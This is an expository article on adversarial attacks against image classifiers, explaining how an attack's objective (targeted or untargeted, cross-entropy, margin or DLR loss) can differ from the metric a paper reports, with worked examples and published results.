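# When an adversarial attack optimises one quantity and the paper reports another

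## What an attack optimises and what a paper reports

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or an output of the attacker's choosing. The standard setting is image classification, where a classifier computes a score (a logit) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and keep the same order. Very small changes to an image can change which class scores highest. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel to make a classifier mislabel images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

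An adversarial attack searches for a change to an input, within a size limit, that raises or lowers a chosen quantity, such as the probability of one particular wrong class. The paper that presents the attack, or a defence against it, then reports a percentage, such as the share of images the model still classifies correctly. The quantity and the percentage may concern different events. For example, an attack may use the full size limit trying to make the model classify a cat as a lorry, yet leave the label "cat" in place. The paper then counts the image as correctly classified, even if a different change of the same size would have made the model label it "dog".

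Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal can be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). The usual assumption about knowledge is that the attacker can read everything inside the model. The capability is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by some norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

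### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image, y its correct class, z(k) the score of class k, p(k) its probability, and δ the change that the attacker adds. An untargeted attack looks for a δ no larger than ε such that some wrong class outscores y on x + δ. That condition is either true or false. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips it, so it has no useful gradient (the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises a function fastest). Attackers therefore optimise a smooth stand-in, a surrogate loss L. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem in this form:

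maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attacks commonly use one of two losses. Cross-entropy is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the correct class y, and it grows as that probability falls. The margin is the largest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score z(y), and it is positive exactly when the model errs. Some papers, including *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), flip the margin's sign and minimise it.

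For a targeted attack the label and the direction both change. With t as the chosen wrong class, the problem becomes:

minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses the targeted problem as the general form and obtains the untargeted one by replacing t with y and reversing the sign of the loss. This means changing only one or two lines of code, which is partly why it is easy to run one version and describe the result as if it came from the other.

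### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve either problem approximately. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. For an L∞ budget, one untargeted step is

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ]

where x′ is the current altered image, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves each pixel up or down by α. Then it projects. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four steps in the same direction take the pixel to 108; a fifth would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. After a fixed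 number of steps the attack should return the best point it has visited. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the search from many random points, since the loss has many separate local maxima.

The two versions of the loss push on the scores quite differently. Take an invented picture of a tabby cat with scores of 5.0 for "tabby", 4.5 for "tiger cat" and −1.0 for "lorry", and suppose there are no other classes. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.002. The gradient of cross-entropy on the correct class, which Croce and Hein write out, is

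−(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(k) ∇z(k), with the sum over the wrong classes k.

In an untargeted step, the score for "tabby" has a weight of −0.38, "tiger cat" has +0.38 and "lorry" has almost zero. Nearly all of the step goes towards raising "tiger cat" above "tabby", which is only half a point ahead.

When the same attack targets "lorry", the step follows the negative gradient of the cross-entropy on "lorry", and the weights become +1.00 for "lorry", −0.62 for "tabby" and −0.38 for "tiger cat". The step still works against the correct class, "tabby", but also against "tiger cat", the only wrong class that was close to winning. Carlini and colleagues point out more generally that untargeted attacks mostly reduce confidence in the right answer while targeted attacks increase confidence in another, so the two are not inverses.

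The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases, in which the target is a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach for each image, or the hardest. Choosing the easiest class amounts to a slower untargeted attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which for the tabby would be the lorry.

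### The numbers that papers report

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) notes that with a budget set by a norm of this kind, the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Papers instead measure accuracy under a particular attack, and many call the result "robust accuracy". If the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, the figure is accuracy under targeted attack. An image counts as a failure whenever its final label is wrong, even if that label is not the one the attacker wanted.

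Targeted success rate counts only the images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. "Attack success rate" on its own may mean this, the share of images given any wrong label, or something else. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, gives formulas for the targeted and untargeted rates, which differ in their denominators as well as their success conditions. The untargeted rate divides by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the targeted rate divides by the number of all images.

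Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores (ordinary accuracy is "top-1"). It is common on ImageNet because many of the classes resemble each other. Top-5 results depend strongly on the attack's objective. An untargeted attack can succeed by swapping the two highest-scoring classes, which leaves the right class in the top five. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) reports top-5 figures for this reason, arguing that a distant target pulls the image away from all the leading classes at once. However, it uses an unusual definition, based on whether the model's own prediction on the clean image, rather than the true label, stays in the top five.

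The last common measure is distance. Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that produces an error. Their success rate is not very informative, because any attack should eventually succeed if it can change an image without limit, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance. For the same search, the median distance is closely tied to accuracy at a fixed budget. If the median is below the budget, the attack succeeds on more than half the images within that budget. Dong and colleagues report both measures for a CIFAR-10 model (CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes) trained on adversarial examples, and their results fit this pattern. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, one iterative attack gave a median of 0.030 and an accuracy of 48.3%, and another gave 0.032 and 50.9%.

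That link does not hold across papers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) names success rate at a fixed budget and median perturbation size as incompatible criteria that make published attacks hard to compare, and points to curves of accuracy against budget as a way around this. Both numbers can be read from such a curve, since its height at any budget is the accuracy there and it crosses 50% at the median perturbation size.

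### The same run with different denominators

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. An untargeted attack turns 20 of those 80 into errors, and it replaces one wrong label with another on 10 of the 20 images that were already wrong. Accuracy falls by 20 points to 60%. The attack causes errors on 25% of the initially correct images (20 of 80), changes the prediction on 30% of all images, and leaves 40% of all images with a wrong label. Different papers would call each of these three percentages an attack success rate.

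*RobustBlack* counts changed predictions over all inputs, and Djilani and colleagues observe that this equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) counts only images the model initially classified correctly, so its success rate is 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy). Here that is 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%.

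Attacks sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and the conversion is exact only if that doesn't happen or the count leaves those images out. If the attack repaired two of the 20 initial errors, measured accuracy would be 62% and the formula would give a success rate of 22.5%, although the attack had still succeeded on 20 images out of 80. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this effect. For attacks where only the altered images were available, it estimated success rates from the accuracy drop against a similar clean set, and across 684 combinations of model and attack the estimates were 3.09 percentage points too low on average. That error is small compared with most of the gaps in this field, but it is enough to reorder two close competitors.

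Djilani and colleagues prefer a success rate counted only over images the model classified correctly before the attack, because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its clean accuracy. That is a reasonable argument, but the two measures can rank models differently. For example, model A has 90% clean accuracy and 60% under attack, while model B has 70% and 56%. The attack succeeds on a third of the images that A had classified correctly and a fifth of those that B had, so B looks more robust by success rate. But A still classifies more images correctly under attack. A reader needs the clean accuracy as well as the success rate to work out both measures.

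Median distances have the same problem. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. For 100 images, the median over all of them counts those 20 errors as zeros, so it falls at the 37.5th percentile of the 80 correctly classified images (30 of 80). It is therefore no higher than the median over those 80 images alone.

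### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If no allowed perturbation can fool the model on some image, then the perturbation that a given attack finds cannot fool it either. So every image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards accuracy under that attack, and

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack that stays within the budget.

The upper bound on robust accuracy is valid whatever the attack optimised. It holds for a targeted attack, for random noise, and even for an "attack" that returns every image unchanged, where the bound equals clean accuracy. A valid bound can therefore be too loose to be useful. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, an approach Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder to carry out in practice.

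*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines robustness as the absence of any adversarial input near the image, and measured robustness as the attack's failure to return one. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They contrast it with the sampling error from a random test set, which can make an estimate too high or too low and shrinks with more data. An attack that misses adversarial examples always makes the model look safer than it is, and testing more images does not correct this. For one published defence on CIFAR-10, they put the gap at more than 65 percentage points.

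A weak search also makes a model look more robust on the other metrics, because it produces too low a success rate and too large a median distance. The search may be weak because of a badly chosen objective, too few steps or a bad step size, and a reader can't tell which from the final percentage.

### Goal mismatch and loss mismatch

An objective can fail to fit the metric in two ways, and the remedies are different.

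Goal mismatch means that the attack optimises for one event and the metric counts another. In the tabby example, a targeted attack towards "lorry" might use up its budget with the scores at 3.1 for "tabby", 2.2 for "tiger cat" and 2.9 for "lorry". The label is still "tabby", so accuracy under targeted attack counts the answer as correct. An untargeted attack with the same budget had only to close the original half-point gap between "tabby" and "tiger cat". The optimiser worked well here but was given the wrong objective, and more steps towards "lorry" would not necessarily help.

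This combination dates back to at least 2016, when *Adversarial examples in the physical world* included an attack aimed at the least likely class and reported top-1 and top-5 accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The mismatch did little harm there, because the attack caused most images to be misclassified even at fairly small budgets. More recently, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the L2 distortion that targeted and untargeted attacks need. It found that targeted attacks need slightly more, and that the gap narrows as images get larger. But a small gap in distortion can still produce a large gap in accuracy if the attack budget falls between the two, which seems more likely on a model with real resistance to attack.

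In a loss mismatch, the attack aims for the event that the metric counts but optimises a loss that does not track it. Croce and Hein give an example. When a network is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes no prediction, yet on one CIFAR-10 model this restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The attack already had the right goal, so only the loss needed to change. The margin loss does not saturate in this way, though extreme scaling can defeat it too.

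The table pairs common objectives with the number each one serves.

| What the attack optimises | Metric it serves | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy on the correct class | Accuracy under untargeted attack, as a bound on robust accuracy | Loss mismatch when the gradient vanishes |
| Raise the margin (best wrong score minus correct score) | The same | Search may still stall in a local maximum |
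| Lower cross-entropy on one random wrong class | Targeted success rate for an average target | Goal mismatch if the paper reports accuracy |
| Lower cross-entropy on the least likely class | Targeted success rate for a distant target | Goal mismatch, usually worse, if the paper reports accuracy |
| Run a targeted attack on each wrong class and count any error | Accuracy, as a bound on robust accuracy | Costly with many classes |
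| Lift the fifth-best wrong class above the correct one | Top-5 accuracy | Asks for more than an ordinary error needs |
| Find the smallest change that causes an error | Median perturbation size; accuracy at every budget | Depends on whether initial errors count as zero |

A targeted loss can be a valid way to measure robust accuracy, for example when an attack targets each wrong class in turn. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built as a minimum test for defences, measures robust accuracy with four attacks, two of which are targeted and try nine target classes each. Those nine cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only a few of the 999 on ImageNet, so the choice of targets matters there.

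## What the metrics imply about one another

A targeted attack can end in three ways for each image. The model may still give the correct class, it may give the attacker's target class, or it may give some other wrong class. If a, s and o are the shares of images with these outcomes, then

a + s + o = 1.

Here a is the accuracy under targeted attack and s is the targeted success rate. Because o cannot be negative, s is at most 1 − a. Robust accuracy, written r below, is at most a, since any attack gives an upper bound on it. Putting these together gives

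r ≤ a = 1 − s − o ≤ 1 − s.

If the targeted success rate is 90%, robust accuracy is at most 10%, but if it is 5%, robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 95%. In the second case, the model could classify all the remaining images correctly, or it could give them all wrong labels other than the attacker's target. Readers can't tell which from the targeted success rate alone.

The inequality assumes that the target is never the correct class and that the two rates have the same denominator. If an attack on CIFAR-10 draws its target at random from all ten classes, the target will be the correct class for about a tenth of the images, and a "success" on those is a correct prediction. If s covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the bound becomes r ≤ c(1 − s), where c is clean accuracy. With c at 80% and s at 90%, robust accuracy is at most 8%.

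A high targeted success rate is strong evidence for an attack because anyone can check that each altered image is within the budget and that the model mislabels it. Hitting a chosen class is also harder in principle than causing any error, so an attack paper that reports the targeted success rate understates how often the attack could cause some error. A low targeted success rate is weaker evidence for a defence, because a defence paper makes a claim about every allowed change and every wrong class. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack can succeed. If an ImageNet model is tested against one random target per image, the other 998 wrong classes remain untested for that image.

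How weak that evidence is can be worked out. Suppose the targeted attack is perfect, so it reaches a target whenever some allowed change would. For each image, let m be the number of wrong classes within reach, out of K − 1. The image is robust only if m is zero, and a random target succeeds with probability m/(K − 1). A vulnerable image has an m of at least 1 and at most K − 1, so averaging over images gives

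s ≤ 1 − r ≤ (K − 1)s.

On CIFAR-10, with nine wrong classes, a targeted success rate of 5% is compatible with any robust accuracy from 55% to 95%. On ImageNet, a success rate of about 0.1% is compatible with a robust accuracy of zero. Real attacks miss some reachable targets, so the lower bound on robust accuracy no longer holds, and a low success rate proves even less than these wide ranges suggest.

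### One nearby class among 999

A simple geometric example illustrates the ImageNet extreme. Suppose an image lies 2 units from the region of one wrong class, and the regions of the other 998 all lie 6 units away in the opposite direction. The attacker's budget is 4 units.

An untargeted attack moves an image 2 units towards the near class and causes an error. If every image in the test set is like this one, robust accuracy is 0%.

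A random-target attack picks the near class once in 999 times. Otherwise it picks a far class, moves the image 4 units towards it and stops 2 units short. The image is then still inside the correct region and 6 units from the near class, which the attack could easily have reached. The model therefore labels about 99.9% (998/999) of such images correctly.

This result depends on the directions in which the classes lie. If the far classes lay behind the near one, an attack on any of them would cross into the near class after 2 units and end there. Targeted success would still be about 0.1%, but accuracy would be 0% and the other 99.9% of images would fall under o. The same targeted success rate can therefore occur with almost any accuracy. Real networks are presumably somewhere between these two cases, since a targeted step usually also works against the correct class, as it did for the tabby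 cat.

### Two models that change places

The choice of objective can also reverse a comparison between models. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each have ten classes, 100 test images and a budget of 4 units. In model A, every image has one wrong class at 2 units and the other eight at 6 units in the opposite direction. In model B, 60 images have no wrong class within 4 units, and the other 40 have all nine wrong classes within 3 units. In this example, an attack that fails to reach its target leaves the correct label in place.

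| Metric, with perfect attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy under random-target attack | 89% | 60% |
| Targeted success rate | 11% | 40% |

Both targeted measures favour model A, although an attacker who wants any error succeeds on every image A classifies. If f is the share of vulnerable images and m is now the average number of wrong classes within reach on those images, robust accuracy is 1 − f and accuracy under random targets is 1 − fm/(K − 1). Model A has f = 1 and m = 1, while model B has f = 0.4 and m = 9. The two accuracies rank a pair of models in opposite orders whenever one model has a larger f but a smaller fm. A defence could cause this by moving most wrong classes further away while leaving the nearest one where it was.

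Model A is the safer choice against an attacker who needs a particular, randomly assigned class. Some threats are roughly like this. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues note, the defender may care only about malicious programs that the model labels as harmless. The targeted numbers are then the right ones to report, as long as the paper makes no claims about other errors.

### Attacking every wrong class

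Targeted attacks on every wrong class can recover robust accuracy because an error exists within the budget exactly when some change δ lets some wrong class t outscore the correct class y. The order in which one searches over δ and t makes no difference to the largest value found:

max over δ of max over t of [z(t) − z(y)] = max over t of max over δ of [z(t) − z(y)].

The left side is the untargeted problem with the margin as its objective, and the right side is the best result from K − 1 separate targeted problems. If each search finds its true maximum, the two sides agree on every image.

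The scoring has to take the worst case for each image before averaging. Suppose an evaluator attacks model A nine times, each time moving the target one place further along the list of classes, and each image's near class is equally often at each of the nine positions. Every run leaves 89% of images correct, so the average over runs and the result of the strongest run are both 89%. But each image fails in one of the nine runs, so accuracy over all nine runs is 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this worst-case scoring for each image whenever an evaluation uses a collection of attacks.

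The distance from an image to the nearest error is the smallest of its distances to the separate wrong classes. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) uses this in an algorithm for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the point in a region that is closest to the original image and where a given wrong class ties with the correct one is therefore a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The algorithm solves this problem for each wrong class and keeps the shortest change.

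Repeating this in every region would give the exact minimum distance, but there are far too many regions to check. The attack checks only 400 or 500, sampling near the best point found so far, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the minimum.

Searching all 999 wrong classes also takes a lot of computation. A sensible way to reduce it is to try only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) does this in one of its search methods, with three classes on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ten on ImageNet. The result is then not guaranteed to equal robust accuracy, even if each search is perfect, because the nearest class might not be among those tried.

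### When cross-entropy favours a correct prediction

An untargeted attack doesn't require choosing a target class, but it still needs a loss to maximise, and the input with the highest loss is not always misclassified. For example, an attacker could produce either of two outputs from a ten-class model within the budget.

| Output | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
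| Correct prediction, rest spread evenly | 0.20 | 0.089 | 1.61 | −0.81 |
| Error, with two classes sharing all the probability | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose an output where the model is unsure but right over one with lower cross-entropy where the model is wrong, even though the second is the adversarial example. Vanishing gradients in saturated networks are a different problem, because they make the maximum hard to find. Here, a perfect optimiser would find the maximum of the loss and still return a correctly classified image.

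The reason is visible when cross-entropy is written in terms of score differences, as Le and colleagues do:

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp[z(k) − z(y)]), with the sum over the wrong classes k.

The margin uses only the largest of those differences, while cross-entropy adds a contribution from every wrong class. Nine wrong classes that are each well behind the correct class can therefore add more to the cross-entropy than one that is slightly ahead. In the first row, each wrong class contributes 0.44, for a total of 4, while in the second a single class contributes 1.22.

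Le and colleagues also give the limits of the overlap. An error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class can have at most half the probability. A correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between those limits, an evaluator can't tell from the loss alone whether the prediction is right. With two classes the limits coincide, so this ambiguity disappears, and cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does.

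### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, make this overlap part of a general argument about adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attacker has altered. The usual formulation is a zero-sum game. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss, and the defender changes the network's weights to lower the same loss. Ideally that loss would be the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but in practice researchers substitute a smooth upper bound such as cross-entropy. (In natural logarithms, cross-entropy is an upper bound only after division by log 2, which doesn't change where its maximum lies.)

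Replacing the error with an upper bound is reasonable for the defender, since forcing the bound down to near zero forces the error down with it. The attacker has no such guarantee, because the bound can rise a long way while the error stays at zero, as in the first row of the table above. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise the error itself, or a lower bound on it, while the defender keeps minimising an upper bound. The two players then optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

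They replace the attacker's objective with the margin, maximised over both the change to the input and the wrong class. They prove that if the maximum is positive, the change that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it isn't, no adversarial example exists within the budget. This restates the original problem exactly, rather than bounding it, and uses differentiable functions.

They show the difference on a small linear classifier. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂). The correct class has score −x₂, and the two wrong classes have scores −x₁ and x₁. At the starting point (0, −1), the three scores are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move the point a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

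Maximising cross-entropy moves the point to (0, −0.2). The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the predicted label is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.97. Maximising the margin for the second wrong class moves the point to about (0.57, −0.43). The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the point is misclassified, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. Moving along x₁ raises one wrong class's score and lowers the other's, and at this budget cross-entropy is highest when the two scores are equal.

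The resulting attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate projected gradient search on the margin of each wrong class, then keeps the change with the largest margin.

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Model accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA, using 30 steps and no restarts, ran about five times faster on average. This is good evidence that a simple margin attack on every class can nearly match a much more elaborate procedure. The evidence for BETA in particular is weaker, because AutoAttack's targeted component, run alone for 30 steps, did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine models and tied on the ninth.

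Replacing cross-entropy with the margin also made less difference than the counterexamples might suggest. On a network that Robey and colleagues trained with PGD and stopped at its best point in training, 40 steps of PGD left 45.9% of images correctly classified and ten steps of BETA left 43.6%. At the end of the same training run, PGD left 39.5% and BETA left 40.2%, so BETA had become the slightly weaker attack. A perfect search could never do worse with the margin than with cross-entropy, so this reversal must come from imperfect search.

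The team also trained networks on the changes that BETA finds. Training with PGD often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. The most informative figure is the lowest accuracy across the team's five test attacks. For ten-step PGD training, it was 43.6% at the best point in training and 39.5% at the end. For ten-step BETA training, it was 44.3% and 44.1%. BETA training was therefore slightly better at its best point and largely avoided the later decline.

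Robey and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the wrong surrogate loss. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't isolate it, because BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it therefore does about nine times as much work per image as PGD with the same number of steps. Training against nine cross-entropy attacks with random starts would have been a useful comparison. BETA's work per image also grows with the number of classes, so the method would need a great deal of computation on ImageNet.

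### What theory says about minimising the surrogate

Adversarial training can be unsound even with a correct attacker. With two classes, attackers who maximise cross-entropy and those who maximise the margin choose the same changes, so the game that Robey and colleagues propose is identical to ordinary adversarial training. Frank and Niles-Weed studied this two-class case in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) and found that cross-entropy can still fail.

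They call a loss adversarially consistent if, for every distribution of data, driving the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error to its minimum. Let φ(u) be the loss when the correct label has a signed score u, so that positive u means a correct prediction. Under mild conditions on φ, they prove that the loss is adversarially consistent if and only if, for some u,

½φ(u) + ½φ(−u) < φ(0).

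In other words, when both labels are equally likely, committing to one of them must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, satisfies this, because convexity means that the average of the losses at u and −u is never below the loss at zero. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − u/ρ, 0)), does satisfy it. This loss is constant for all errors, falls linearly as u goes from 0 to ρ, and is constant beyond ρ.

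Their counterexample puts all the data in a ball, with both labels equally likely everywhere, and lets the attacker move any point to any other. Always predicting the same label gives an error of 50%, the lowest possible. A different classifier gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point −1/n. As n grows, all its scores approach zero and its worst-case convex loss approaches the minimum. But the sign at the centre always differs from the sign elsewhere, so the attacker can make every prediction wrong, and the worst-case error stays at 100%.

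This distribution is extreme, and the theorem shows only that convex losses fail on some distributions, so it doesn't prove that adversarial training with cross-entropy fails on photographs. It does contradict any general claim that the right attacker restores all the guarantees of ordinary training. Robey and colleagues leave the analysis of BETA in these terms to future work.

Other theorists have looked for losses with stronger guarantees. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that consistency does not determine how quickly the error approaches its minimum, and studies bounds on that rate. For classification with more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proposes a family of smooth losses with guarantees for a restricted set of models, such as those an algorithm can search. It also reports higher robustness and much better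 clean accuracy than TRADES, a widely used training method that balances the two.

### Why average loss cannot rank models

Le and colleagues prove that average loss under attack can rank models differently from robust accuracy, even when the attacker finds the exact maximum loss. The two rankings match for all datasets, budgets and models only if the loss is a positive multiple of the classification error plus a constant that depends on the correct label. Such a loss has one value for all correct predictions of a class and another for all errors on that class. A loss that reflects confidence gives more detail than accuracy about how close each image came to an error, but it cannot guarantee the same ranking.

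Accuracy and cross-entropy under attack can rank two models in opposite orders, even when the gap in accuracy is as large as possible. Suppose that, whatever the attacker does, model C gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of nine wrong classes about 0.099, while model D gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. C's accuracy is 100% and D's is 0%, but C has the worse cross-entropy, 2.21 compared with 0.71.

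Averaging the margin has the same defect, even though its sign shows whether the model misclassifies any single image (positive means an error). Suppose model C has a worst-case margin of −0.01 on each of 100 images, while model D has +0.01 on 99 images and −10 on the last. C's robust accuracy is 100% and D's is 1%, yet D has the lower average margin, −0.09 against −0.01, because one very confident correct prediction outweighs 99 narrow errors. Le and colleagues prove that averaging the DLR loss used in AutoAttack, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, can also cause such reversals.

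They also compared a CIFAR-10 network with eight others, using the strongest changes their search could find. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first network under all three kinds of budget they tested. They then chose images on which one network was wrong with a low loss and the other was right with a higher loss. Those images show that the extreme case can occur with real networks, but they don't show how often it does, because they were picked for that purpose.

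An attack can still use a smooth loss in its search. It can follow any gradient that leads to errors, and the evaluator can then count the errors. Le and colleagues recommend this approach.

### Minimum distance and accuracy at a fixed budget

Median distance and fixed-budget accuracy both count actual errors, and they too can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose an exact search finds these distances to the nearest error for five images:

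- Model E: 1, 1, 9, 9, 9
- Model F: 3, 3, 3, 4, 4

The median distance is 9 for E and 3 for F, which makes E look three times as robust as F. But at a budget of 2, the attack succeeds on two of E's five images, both at distance 1, and on none of F's five, so robust accuracy is 60% for E and 100% for F.

E's accuracy drops to 60% at a budget of 1 and stays there until 9. F's accuracy stays at 100% until a budget of 3, where it drops to 40%, and it reaches zero at 4. The accuracy-budget curves cross at 3, so F is more robust below that budget and E is more robust above it. Neither a single median nor the accuracy at a single budget can show this crossing.

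The mean distance equals the area under the accuracy curve on the same graph, which is 5.8 for E and 3.4 for F. The mean therefore increases with robustness at any budget, including budgets larger than the threat model allows. If a defence claims robustness only up to a budget of 2, E's three images at distance 9 are no better than images at distance 3.

A minimum-distance attack provides the whole curve of accuracy against budget from a single run, since the evaluator only has to count how many distances exceed each budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each point. To reduce the computation, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

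A stated budget is still ambiguous unless it specifies whether the limit applies to each image or to the average over the test set. With an average limit, the attacker can make small changes to easy images and larger changes to harder ones. An average of 2 units gives a total of 10 for the five images. On E, this total covers both images at distance 1 and eight-ninths of an image at distance 9. (The theory allows fractions, which can be read as attacking that image with probability 8/9.) E's accuracy falls to 42%. On F, the same total covers three images at distance 3 and a quarter of one at distance 4, so accuracy falls to 35%. E is now ahead again, although F led by 100% to 60% when the limit of 2 applied to each image.

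This effect is considerable on a real network. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 84.6%, using a nominal L∞ budget of 8/255 throughout. The lowest accuracy they found was 55.5% when the budget limited each image's distance, 25.2% when it limited the root mean square of the distances, and 12.9% when it limited their average.

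## Experiments that change only the attack's objective

Most of the examples in the last section were invented, and real networks may be less extreme. Measuring how much the objective matters in practice requires keeping the model, budget and computation fixed and changing only the loss or the target. Several published comparisons come close to this, but others also change the number of steps or restarts, so the reader has to separate the two effects.

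### Three losses in the same attack

Croce and Hein made a large comparison of this kind while developing AutoAttack. They attacked 43 published models trained to resist L∞ changes, and gave every attack 100 steps and five restarts. They ran each attack with cross-entropy, with the margin, and with a new loss that they called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are the scores in descending order, it is

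DLR = [best wrong score − z(y)] / (q₁ − q₃).

The numerator is the margin, so DLR is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores. For the tabby cat, with scores of 5.0, 4.5 and −1.0, the margin is −0.5 and DLR is −0.5/6.0, or about −0.083. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes the margin to −50 but doesn't change DLR, so large scores alone don't weaken this attack.

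Croce and Hein ran each loss with ordinary PGD at three fixed step sizes, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. They also used their own version, Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. With APGD, the average accuracy over the 43 models was 54.0% under cross-entropy, 49.5% under the margin loss and 48.5% under DLR.

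These averages combine many small differences with a few very large ones. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models, from Mądry et al., Alayrac et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al., and Wang and Zhang. The attack is PGD with momentum and a step size of one quarter of the perturbation budget.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 60.6% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
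| Wang and Zhang | 69.1% | 65.8% | 48.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | 40.2% | 50.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 85.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

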